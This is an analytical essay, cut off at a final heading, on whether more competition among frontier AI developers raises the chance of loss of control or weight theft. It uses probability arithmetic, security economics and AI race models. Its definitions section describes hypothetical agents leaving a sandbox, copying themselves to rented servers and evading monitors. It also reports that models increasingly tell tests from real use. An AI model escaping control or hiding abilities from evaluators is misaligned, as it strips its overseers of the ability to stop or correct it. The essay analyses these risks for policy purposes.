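# Does More Competition Among Frontier AI Developers Make Loss of Control or Weight Theft More Likely?

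## What counts as competition, loss of control and weight theft

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Few companies qualify, because training these models takes a great deal of money and computing power. In late 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all American, with Meta and several Chinese companies some way behind. US officials have reportedly considered keeping the number of such companies small. One safety argument for doing so is that the more companies build these systems, the more likely it is that one of them will have a serious accident or break-in.

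The claim under test is that more competition among frontier developers raises the chance that at least one of them loses control of an AI system or has its model weights stolen. The main rival claim is that competition disciplines developers, because customers, investors and staff can leave a company that has failed for one that has not.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its developer's authority and the developer cannot reliably stop or correct it. The worry is mostly about agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by running code, opening web pages and sending messages without a person approving each step.

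Suppose a developer gives an agent a programming task in a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from the internet. The agent finds a gap and starts sending requests to an outside website, but an engineer notices within the hour and ends the run. This meets only half of the definition of loss of control, because the system acted without authority but the developer could stop it. A contained unauthorised action like this is the mildest case, and developers disclosed several unauthorised actions by their agents in 2026. In a more serious case, the agent copies itself to rented servers and the developer spends weeks finding them and shutting them down. In the most serious case, nobody can stop or correct the system, and the damage is permanent.

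Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI dangers of every kind, grade harm in a similar way. Local harms affect particular people or places. Catastrophic harms affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, while existential harms are irrecoverable. They point out that nobody can learn from an existential failure. The evidence on loss of control therefore comes from local harms, and any claim about existential harm is an extrapolation.

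Even the small failures are hard to count. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A dangerous ability can therefore go unnoticed until after release.

### Weight theft, distillation and open weights

Model weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until a model's outputs are good. Anyone else who obtains the weights and has enough computing power can run the model outside the developer's monitoring and usage rules, and can train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests.

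Weight theft is copying a model's weights without permission, by intrusion or through an insider. The developer still has the original, so it may not notice the theft, and it has no way to take the copy back.

In distillation, a company sends a rival's model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. This is often reported as theft, but the company never obtains the weights. It gains only some of the model's abilities, whereas a thief who has the weights gets all of them at once. The rival can also respond to distillation by limiting or closing the accounts that send the questions.

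An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. Nobody needs to steal those weights, although the developer may still hold unreleased models that are worth stealing. Publication does not protect against loss of control, since a developer can lose control of an agent in its own laboratory before releasing the weights. If every developer published its models immediately, there would be almost no weight theft, but dangerous abilities would still spread, so a low theft rate is not always a good sign.

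The two risks also differ in who has to act. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction and cyberattacks as malicious use. That division fits here because theft requires an attacker who thinks the weights are worth the effort, while a system can escape its developer's control without one. An AI system copying its own weights to a computer outside the developer's reach is a borderline case. It is treated here as loss of control because no outsider has to break in.

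### Four meanings of "more competition"

People who say that frontier AI has become more competitive may mean any of these things:

- There are more developers.
- The lead is smaller, the lead being how far, in time or capability, the first developer is ahead of the second.
- The prize for being first is larger.
- More firms are sharing the same stock of chips, researchers and security engineers, so each has less.

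The number of developers, the size of the lead and the prize for winning can each change without the others changing. Suppose there are three developers, with A six months ahead of B and C. If D enters with its own money and chips, a year behind A, the number of developers rises but A's lead is still six months. If instead B closes to within a month of A, the lead shrinks but there are still three developers. If a government promises a huge contract to whoever first automates AI research, the prize grows without changing the number of developers or the lead.

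If B and C merge and pool their chips, only two developers remain, but the merged firm can train larger models than B or C could alone and may catch A sooner. Consolidation, meaning a fall in the number of frontier developers through merger, exit or government limits, can therefore make the race closer.

Evidence about one aspect of competition may not apply to another. Showing that a narrow lead makes developers careless does not show that fewer developers would be more careful. Even by itself, splitting resources among companies could raise or lower the risk. A company that can hire only a third of the good security engineers will guard its weights worse, but if it also has only a third of the chips, it will take longer to build anything dangerous.

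The financial reward for being among the leading AI developers is large. In *AI*, a newsletter post of 26 November, Parekh (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion and said OpenAI's was on course for about $70 billion. He valued each company at around $1.2 trillion, Anthropic having sold shares to the public for the first time the week before. These figures don't measure the extra reward for being first rather than second, which may so far be modest, since the two companies are so close in value.

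### The exposure effect and the incentive effect

More competition could change the risk in two ways. The exposure effect is the change in risk from having more developers that could fail, assuming each one's conduct stays the same. For example, a new company exactly as careful as the existing ones adds one more sandbox that might leak and one more set of weights to steal. The incentive effect is the change in risk that occurs because rivalry alters how fast or how carefully each developer works.

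If developers' conduct stays the same, adding another developer cannot make a first failure less likely, so the exposure effect never lowers risk. The incentive effect can raise or lower it. Grey and Segerie list competitive pressure as a "risk amplifier", arguing that races push companies to deploy systems before testing them properly. The rival claim is that competition disciplines developers, in which case the incentive effect would lower risk. If competition made companies careful enough, this could outweigh the added exposure, and six companies would be safer than three.

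How strong the effect of competition can be depends on who bears the losses from a failure. The hazard externality is the part of the danger a developer creates that falls on others, and that the developer therefore leaves out of its own calculation. A company whose agent damages strangers' computers may lose customers, but it does not bear all of the strangers' losses. In a weight theft, the developer loses an expensive trade secret, so it has a selfish reason to guard the weights, and a close rival strengthens that reason. The harm the thief later does with the model still falls mostly on other people. The same change in competition could therefore improve security against theft while making developers hastier with their agents, so the two risks need separate treatment.

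"Worst-case risk" in this debate means the chance that at least one developer fails. A customer choosing a supplier might reasonably care about the average chance per developer instead. The chance of any failure matters more to everyone else, because an uncontrolled system or a stolen model does not stay with the company that lost it, and other developers' caution does not undo the failure. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If a newcomer is more careful than every existing developer and the others carry on as before, the average falls but the chance of at least one failure rises.

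A weakness of the measure is that it counts every failure above some threshold equally. A thief who steals weights from a company a year behind the leaders may gain little that he could not download for free. Judging how much the thief gains requires knowing how far apart the developers are.

### The field in late 2026

The number of frontier developers depends on how close to the best model a company must be to count as one. A convenient measure is the Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, a research organisation, which combines more than 50 tests of AI models into a single score. Among models released up to mid-June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed at 155.1 and Meta's Muse Spark at 154.6. Models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek and from the American company xAI scored between 149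 and 153. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, all nine companies were within eleven months of the top score, but only OpenAI and Anthropic were within five.

Google has since closed its gap. Its new model scored 59 points and took first place on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). Anthropic's best model then had 58 points, OpenAI's 57 and Meta's 50. Anthropic retook the lead in November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

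TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a dated list of releases, lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released between 9 and 18 November. By the end of the month, Parekh reported Anthropic and OpenAI tied at about 174 on Epoch AI's index and called the frontier a two-horse race. But the order was different on Arena, a website where users vote blind between pairs of answers. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly ranking, reports that in the week to 22 November Google held the top three places on Arena, Meta the fourth and Anthropic the seventh.

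A fair working count is three frontier developers, or four with Meta. Two is defensible on a strict reading. A generous reading gives 12, the number of companies that Bengio and colleagues found had published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. All of these counts rest largely on models the public knows about, but a developer can also lose control of an unreleased model or have its weights stolen. Parekh also describes an OpenAI chart on which an unreleased internal model outperforms anything the company sells.

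The leading model changes often. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for 352 days. After that, 17 more models led in turn up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each and a maximum of 98 days. These numbers overstate the turnover among companies. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change at the top, even when the difference is within the margin of error. It also counts models rather than companies, and a company's new model often replaces its own earlier one. From o1-mini in September 2024 to o3-pro in June 2025, the leading model changed four times, but the leading company changed only twice, from OpenAI to Google and back.

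Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January, or 8 points on its index. The conversion into months is rough, since 8 points would take nearly seven months at the long-run rate of 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

The lag is longer for hacking ability, which matters most to anyone worried about misuse of a stolen model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and placed it four to seven months behind the leading closed models. AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI put its successor, GLM-5.3, six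 to seven months behind.

These lags put a rough upper limit on what a thief gains. If the pattern holds, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best in about half a year. Half a year is still a long time if defenders need it to repair their software, and the pattern holds only while some developer near the frontier keeps publishing its weights. Models that lag behind the frontier can also do harm. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

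### Rivalry between companies and between states

Companies compete for customers, staff and investment. The states competing in AI, mainly the United States and China, seek military and economic advantage. The two rivalries only partly overlap, since Chinese developers compete with one another as well as with American ones. A developer's nationality also doesn't reliably predict whether it publishes its models' weights. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max as a closed model in November 2026, and OpenAI has published the weights of some smaller models.

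The distinction between domestic and international competition affects what a limit on the number of companies could do. The US government can reduce the number of American frontier developers but not Chinese ones. A limit might therefore ease the danger if it comes from American companies rushing to beat each other. But if the danger comes from a race with China, the remaining American companies would still be in that race, perhaps with more chips each and more government encouragement to hurry.

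States play another role in weight theft, since the attacker may be a foreign intelligence service. If six American companies are building frontier models instead of three, the service has more targets, but its desire for the best American model is the same.

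## How the odds of one failure grow with the number of developers

Elementary probability gives the size of the exposure effect. Suppose each developer has the same chance p of a serious failure in a given year, and a failure at one developer makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. Each developer then gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. To find the chance that all N of them do, multiply 1 − p by itself N times, which gives (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one developer fails, so:

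chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p, each developer's chance of failure, is 2%, the probability that three developers all avoid failure is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1%, so the chance of at least one failure is 5.9%. With five developers the chance is 9.6%, and with ten it is 18.3%. The 2% and all other numbers in the calculations that follow are illustrations, not estimates. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges, so nobody can supply a reliable value for p.

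| Each developer's chance of failure (illustrative) | At least one of 3 fails | At least one of 5 fails | At least one of 10 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| 30% | 65.7% | 83.2% | 97.2% |

When each developer's chance of failure, p, is small, the chance of at least one failure among N developers is close to N times p, so doubling the number of developers almost doubles the risk. When p is large, the risk levels off near 100% as developers are added. Cutting the field from ten developers to three removes about 70% of the risk if p is 0.2%, but only about a third of it if p is 30%, and at least one failure is then still more likely than not. Someone who thinks p is that high needs a way to lower it, because limiting the number of developers will not reduce the risk enough.

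The length of the dangerous period affects the odds in the same way as the number of developers. If each developer has a 2% chance of failure per year, three developers working for five years have a 26.1% chance of at least one failure, and so do five developers working for three years. Limiting the field to three developers instead of five would therefore not lower the odds if it also stretched the dangerous period from three years to five and left each developer's annual risk unchanged.

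The formula also works when developers differ. Multiplying each one's chance of avoiding failure gives the chance that none fails, and the remainder is the chance of at least one failure. Adding one careless developer with a 10% chance of failure to three developers at 2% raises that chance from 5.9% to 15.3%. Adding five developers at 2% instead would raise it slightly less, to 14.9%. The safety of new developers can therefore matter more than their number. If a government removed one of the careful firms from the group with the careless one, the chance would fall only from 15.3% to 13.6%, whereas making the careless firm as safe as the others would lower it to 7.8%.

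### When failures are linked

The calculation so far treats failures as independent. Suppose instead that they are perfectly correlated, so that all ten developers fail together or none does. The chance of at least one failure is then 2%, and ten developers are no riskier than one. In general, this chance cannot be lower than the riskiest developer's own chance of failure (2%) or higher than the sum of all ten developers' chances (20%). Independence gives 18.3%, which is near the top of that range, so correlation between failures can lower the figure a great deal but raise it only slightly.

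Developers could fail together for several reasons. They train their models in similar ways, so a method that accidentally rewards evading monitors could do so at several companies. A company that distils a rival's model may copy some of its faults. Developers also hire some of the same contractors, and one testing contractor was involved in incidents at several developers in 2026. They run much of the same software, and the US Council of Economic Advisers noted in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that weaknesses common to many firms lead to breaches across them.

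Failures at different developers are probably partly correlated. Suppose half of each developer's 2% chance of failure comes from a shared flaw that would strike everyone at once, and the other half from its own mistakes. The chance of at least one failure among ten developers is then 10.6%, and the chance that all ten fail together is about 1%, compared with practically zero under independence. Ten simultaneous failures could be much worse than one if the world needs other developers' working systems to help it recover.

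Failures can also be linked because developers learn from near misses. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers can justify calling a system safe, makes this point about AI systems within one deployment. If engineers catch a system competently trying to copy its weights out, they will probably watch every similar system more closely. In the paper's extreme example, developers withdraw all their systems after the first clear attempt, so the danger is roughly that an attempt succeeds before anyone catches one.

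The same reasoning extends to rival companies. Suppose ten developers each face one escape attempt that has a 10% chance of success, and engineers catch every attempt that fails. If no developer reacts to another's near miss, the chance of at least one escape is 65.1%. If the first caught attempt makes all ten stop and fix the problem, only the first attempt can succeed, so the chance is 10%. A company can impose such a rule on its own teams, but rivals would have to disclose near misses to each other quickly and then actually stop. The formula leaves out this possible advantage of consolidation.

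Some failures result from the work of more than one developer. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) imagine that one group deploys a powerful system that lacks a key ability, and the system acquires it by finding and using an algorithm that another group released. Three developers form three pairs and ten form 45, so if combinations like this were a large part of the danger, the risk would grow faster than the formula implies.

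The formula also treats one failure as enough for disaster, which is doubtful for loss of control. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argued that the consequences would not necessarily be catastrophic, and pointed out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. If only one loss of control in ten led to catastrophe, ten developers, each with a 2% chance of losing control, would have a 2.0% chance of at least one catastrophe. With three developers the chance would be 0.6%, so the number of developers would still matter, but the absolute difference would be small.

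### Dividing a fixed pool of people and chips

A government limit on the number of developers, N, would probably also change p, the chance that any one developer fails. Race models are meant to capture how rivalry may affect p. Having more chips, researchers and security engineers per company may also affect it.

Suppose a government cuts the field from five firms to two. Five firms with a 2% risk each have a 9.6% chance of at least one failure. Two firms with a risk of q each have the same chance when 1 − (1 − q)² = 9.6%, which makes q about 4.9%. Consolidation therefore raises the total only if each survivor's risk exceeds 4.9%. As a rule of thumb, the total stays the same if each firm's risk grows by the same factor as the number of firms shrinks, which is two and a half here. If extra safety staff reduced each survivor's risk to 1%, the total would fall to 2.0%. If larger models were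 harder to control and raised each survivor's risk to 6%, the total would rise to 11.6%.

The survivors could use up this margin of two and a half, because each could also have two and a half times as many chips. Suppose every hour of work by an AI agent carries the same small chance of an escape, whichever company runs the agent. If the two survivors together ran as many hours as the five firms did before, each survivor's risk would rise to the break-even 4.9%. Consolidation would then leave the overall risk unchanged, because the same dangerous work would be going on at fewer companies.

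Whether the exposure argument supports limiting the number of developers therefore depends on where the danger comes from. Some plausibly comes from having separate organisations, since each must get its own sandboxes right and has managers who might cut corners. Some comes from the total amount of work, which limiting the number of firms might not reduce. If pooling chips produces more capable models sooner, the danger could grow faster than the amount of work.

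### When a thief chooses the target

Loss of control happens at whichever developer makes the mistake, but a thief can compare developers and attack the easiest one. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of success against each of three firms and a 10% chance against a fourth. A thief who could attack only once would choose the fourth firm and have a 10% chance of success. A foreign intelligence service that could attack all four would have a 15.3% chance of at least one success, if its attempts were independent. If the fourth firm were as well protected as the others, it would not improve the first thief's chances, but it would still give the intelligence service another target.

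This holds only among firms whose weights the thief would accept as substitutes, which may exclude a firm well behind the frontier. A thief who wants only the best model has one target, however many other developers there are.

Adding firms also makes it more likely that at least one is badly protected. Suppose each firm has a 5% chance of running security that a capable attacker could easily defeat. By the same formula as before, the chance that at least one firm is this vulnerable is 14.3% with three firms and 40.1% with ten. The average firm is no less secure in the larger group, but a thief can target the weakest one.

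Economists study this as a weakest-link problem. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) considers public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped pay for them. Under its weakest-link rule, the amount everyone enjoys equals the smallest amount anyone contributes. A city's flood defences work like this if each landowner builds one stretch of the wall, because the water comes in at the lowest point.

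Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the rule to computer systems. Each participant i gains v_i if the system holds and pays c_i for each unit of effort, and the chance P that the system holds depends on the smallest effort anyone makes. A participant adds effort until the benefit of one more unit no longer covers its cost. Nobody gains by doing more than the least diligent participant, because the extra effort would not raise the minimum. Varian concludes that reliability depends on the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Lower levels of effort can also be stable, but he treats the level that this participant would choose as the likely outcome because everybody prefers it to the lower ones.

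Suppose, for illustration, that each participant gains 1 if the system holds, and that the chance of a breach is e^(−x), where x is the smallest effort any participant makes. Each participant then wants to add effort until the chance of a breach falls to its own cost per unit of effort. If three participants each have a cost of 0.02, they settle at a 2% chance of a breach. If a fourth joins with a cost of 0.10, all four settle at 10%. As a group, the four would do best at a 4% chance, which equals their average cost. If the fourth's cost were also 0.02, the chance would stay at 2%. This is why Varian finds that reliability falls as participants with differing costs join, while identical participants choose the level of effort that is best for the group, however many there are.

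The model fits AI developers only partly, because they have separate defences and each gains from guarding its own weights even if a thief robs a rival. It better describes the position of the public, for whom it matters little which developer a dangerous AI system came from. Critch and Krueger note that hackers could also steal a dangerous system and run it without realising that it is dangerous, in which case the theft would lead to a loss of control.

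### Do firms spend too little on security?

Weakest-link protection does not by itself lead to serious underspending. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall tends to be smaller under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) also reports the least free riding under that rule in its experiments. The participant who contributes least cannot rely on anyone else to make up the difference.

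The stronger reason to expect underspending is the hazard externality. Suppose a theft would cost the firm 1 and the public 4, and each unit of security effort costs the firm 0.10. Under the same breach formula, the firm stops spending when the chance of a breach has fallen to 10%. If it also counted the public's loss, it would keep spending until the chance fell to 2%. Even a lone developer would underspend in this way, but more developers make the problem worse because each is another target with a 10% chance of a breach instead of 2%.

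Customers cannot easily correct the problem because they cannot see how much a firm spends on security. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, published by the Bank of Canada, presents a model in which firms try to signal their security to clients but still invest too little. In the model, firms invest enough if a regulator sets a minimum standard or if they have to bear more of their clients' losses. But a stolen AI model could also harm people who are not clients.

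Connections between firms can weaken the incentive further. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses the example of airlines deciding whether to pay for baggage checks, where each airline's incentive depends on what the others do. In the 2003 version, identical firms often end up either all investing or all not investing, and the incentive to invest can approach zero as the number of unprotected firms grows. AI developers are in this position to the extent that a thief can get from one to another through a shared supplier. A developer gains less safety from its own defences if they cannot block that route.

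In another model, firms spend too much on protection. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, studied a "weakest-target" game, where the attacker hits only the least protected player. Each player then wants to be slightly better protected than somebody else, so for almost all settings of the game, the players put more effort into protection than would be best for them as a group.

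More rivals can strengthen this effect. Suppose insurance is not worth buying, which is realistic for stolen weights because a backup does not undo the copying. Grossklags and colleagues' equilibrium formula then implies that the less protected of two identical players spends, on average, a third of what it would expect to lose as the target. With five identical players, the least protected one spends four ninths on average. The attacker always succeeds against somebody in this version, so the spending only moves the attack elsewhere. In another version, protection can stop the attack, and if it costs no more than insurance, the only stable outcome without randomising is for everyone to protect themselves fully.

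This is the best theoretical argument that competition improves security, but it depends on every player having something to lose. According to *Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents* (2011), a single participant with little at stake can ruin the incentives and make defence very ineffective. In the simplest weakest-target game, the group does best by leaving one player nearly undefended as a decoy. That is sensible when only the victim is harmed, but it is unacceptable for AI weights because a thief who takes a dangerous model from the decoy can use it against everyone. So an entrant with a valuable business may push its rivals to improve their security, but the worst kind of entrant is probably one with near-frontier weights and little revenue to protect.

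### Fewer firms, more valuable targets

Consolidation should make security easier in some respects, because there are fewer systems to protect and each remaining firm has more money and engineers. But each firm also becomes a more attractive target. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, considers the extreme case of merging all Western development of human-level AI into one project. A single project would probably get more government help with security, but it might also provoke more serious attacks sooner, before its defences were ready. Merging reduces the number of security systems, but may not reduce the number of employees and buildings, and a large enough project could have more ways for attackers to get in than several small ones. Forethought concludes that the net effect on theft is unclear.

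Varian's analysis of attackers compares the defender's cost of effort, divided by what it stands to lose, with the attacker's cost of effort, divided by what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up, and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort, and the attack continues anyway.

Suppose each side pays 1 per unit of effort, and the weights are worth 10 to the firm and 8 to a foreign intelligence service. The service gives up. If consolidation then produces a better model, worth 16 to the service, the service attacks if the firm still counts only 10 as its own loss, but gives up if the weights are now worth 20 to the firm. A merged firm is therefore safer only if its own stake in the weights, or its ability to defend them cheaply, keeps up with their rising value to the attacker.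 A government could make up for a shortfall by paying for security, but Forethought points out that it could also do this for several firms.

The likely effect of centralisation depends on who the thief is. Criminal groups have limited means, so stronger defences at fewer firms could stop them from stealing the weights. China has far greater means and would have more reason to use them against a single American project. Forethought therefore expects centralisation to do more to stop weights from spreading to many groups than to stop China from stealing them.

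## Race models in which more developers mean more risk

Each developer's chance of failure was an input to the calculations so far. Race models are meant to explain it. The modeller specifies what each developer wants and can choose, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own. If developers are less careful in equilibrium when there are more of them, the incentive effect raises risk.

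In three models of AI development, adding developers mostly raises the risk, but for different reasons. Those reasons determine what else, besides having fewer developers, would lower the risk.

### How the leader's safety depends on its lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the oldest of the three models, and later modellers often start from it. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first system. For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3 and loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4.

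The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's "enmity" towards the winner. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a rival's success is 40% as bad as a disaster.

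If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake. When the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses safety s, the second team can win only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

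In this model, adding teams raises the risk by shortening the leader's expected lead. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. On average, n random points divide that range into n + 1 equal stretches, so the expected gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1). That gap is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Halving the lead halves the leader's safety, unless the lead was already long enough for full safety. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 66.7% with two teams and 83.3% with five.

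Only the winning team can cause a disaster in this model, so extra teams raise the risk only by putting competitive pressure on the leader, not by adding more chances of failure.

A newcomer therefore raises the risk only if it ranks first or second. If it ranks lower, Δ and the leader's safety do not change. In this model, a near tie between OpenAI and Anthropic matters far more than a ninth company eleven months behind them. A merger that makes the race closer also raises the risk. If e = 1 and a merger between the second and third teams cuts the lead from 0.6 to 0.2, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

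### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Every team then picks the same safety level, s. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more than losing. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε, but only if that team wins, which happens one time in n. The expected gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). Safety therefore falls as teams are added, because each team is less likely to be the one whose safety level matters.

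In the third case, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Strong teams can then be careful, and only weak ones take large risks. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas using the illustrative values e = 1 and μ = 2.

| Whose capability a team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Only its own | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
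| Everybody's | 41.7% | 53.1% | 67.2% |

In every column, the risk of disaster rises as teams know more about capabilities. Risk is also lowest at other values when teams know nothing about capabilities, but knowing every team's capabilities is not always riskier than knowing only one's own. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams have a 55.6% chance of disaster if each knows only its own capabilities, compared with 41.7% if they also know each other's.

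When teams know everyone's capabilities, or know none, not even their own, adding teams always raises the risk or leaves it at zero. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk if μ is large, meaning that skill counts for much more than cutting corners. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% for two teams but 1.3% for five. The winner takes risks only if it is weak, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. If the same teams knew everyone's capabilities, the risk would instead rise from 9.7% to 21.9%.

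The reversal is a weak argument for more developers, because at e = 0.5, five teams become safer than two only when μ passes about 3.8, when the risk is about 5% for either number. When the risk is large, adding teams increases it. Frontier developers know a good deal about each other because they publish test results and can try each other's released models. They know less about unreleased models, so they fall somewhere between the second and third rows of the table.

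Reducing enmity can improve safety as much as reducing the number of teams. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause" to the model, under which every developer promises to give away part of any enormous profits. This makes losing less painful, because the winner keeps less and the losers may value the causes that receive the rest. If developers value the donations as much as keeping the money, promising to give away half the prize halves the effective enmity, e, and doubles the leader's safety. Going from five teams to two also doubles it on average. The effect of the clause is smaller if developers value the donations less. The promise also has to be believable, and a winner with that much power might be able to break it.

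### Resources that move from safety to speed

The second model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), describes firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes the firm more likely to reach AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes an existential catastrophe, which the paper calls "doom", but slows the AGI's arrival.

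Their central result is that dividing the same total resources among more firms (fragmentation) leads each firm to spend a larger share on speed. The industry as a whole then moves faster, and the danger is greater if AGI arrives. Arithmetic alone doesn't determine whether dividing a fixed pool of resources raises the risk. In this model it does, solely because firms change how they use their resources.

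The model also has a critical market size, the number of firms above which a firm that reaches AGI can expect to lose by it, once the risk of catastrophe is counted. Firms still race beyond that point. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well try to win.

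Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI brings a 40% chance of doom whoever builds it. Every firm loses 20 if doom occurs. Otherwise, the winner of the race gains 10 and the others gain nothing. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it, staying out is worth −8, so each firm races.

A worse catastrophe does not stop the firms from racing. If it lowers each firm's payoff by 200 instead of 20, winning is worth −74 and losing −80, so winning is still better by 6. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result about timing. The catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, and making it larger does not delay deployment.

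The cancellation holds only if the danger is the same whoever wins. A firm that considers itself safer than its rivals has an even stronger reason to race, and that reason grows with the harm doom would do. Suppose a firm thinks its own AGI has a 40% chance of causing doom and its rival's has a 60% chance. Winning is then better than losing by 10 if doom means a loss of 20, and by 46 if it means a loss of 200. Warnings about catastrophe could therefore make a developer race harder if it believes it is safer than its rivals.

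The critical market size also determines whether giving every firm more resources makes doom more or less likely. AGI arrives sooner in either case. Below the critical size, doom becomes less likely because firms use some of the extra resources for safety, but above it, doom becomes more likely. A plausible reason is that above the critical size, firms dread AGI's arrival and hold back partly to delay it. If every firm has more resources, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so holding back achieves less.

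In an industry with few firms, restricting chips could make the remaining firms less safe. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, so that they can work on both safety and capability. In an industry with many firms, the same support would increase the danger. Nobody has measured the prize or the chance of doom well enough to know whether an industry of three or four frontier developers is above the critical size, so a government cannot yet use the model to determine which situation it is in.

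### A related model where two firms are the worst case

The result that more firms mean more recklessness depends on how the modeller sets up the contest. An earlier paper by one of the same authors, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), reaches nearly the opposite result. In its model, N players each choose how much freedom to give their technology. More freedom makes the technology stronger, but freedom beyond some unknown threshold causes a catastrophe for everyone. Only the most reckless player's choice affects the risk. If there is no catastrophe, every player has a product to compete with, and a stronger product is more likely to win the prize.

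A single developer would be fairly safe. Adding a second creates the danger, but developers become less reckless as more join. When there are many, a developer that loosens its restrictions slightly is less likely to change who wins, so it gains less from the extra risk.

Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that two competitors are the worst case if the prize is worth less than the loss from a catastrophe, and three are the worst case if the prize is worth three times the loss. In either case, ten competitors are less reckless than two. But if a small advantage is almost certain to decide who wins, competitors become extremely reckless however many there are.

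Polborn's result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues partly because an extra competitor has a different effect in each model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the newcomer tends to be close behind the leader, which leaves the leader less room to be careful. Polborn's players are evenly matched, and adding one reduces the reward for pulling slightly ahead. Polborn also gives every player the same danger threshold, so their failures are perfectly correlated and extra players add no separate risk. If each player also had its own independent chance of an accident, ten players could still be more dangerous than two, even though each was more careful.

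### The hurdle that makes a lab slow down

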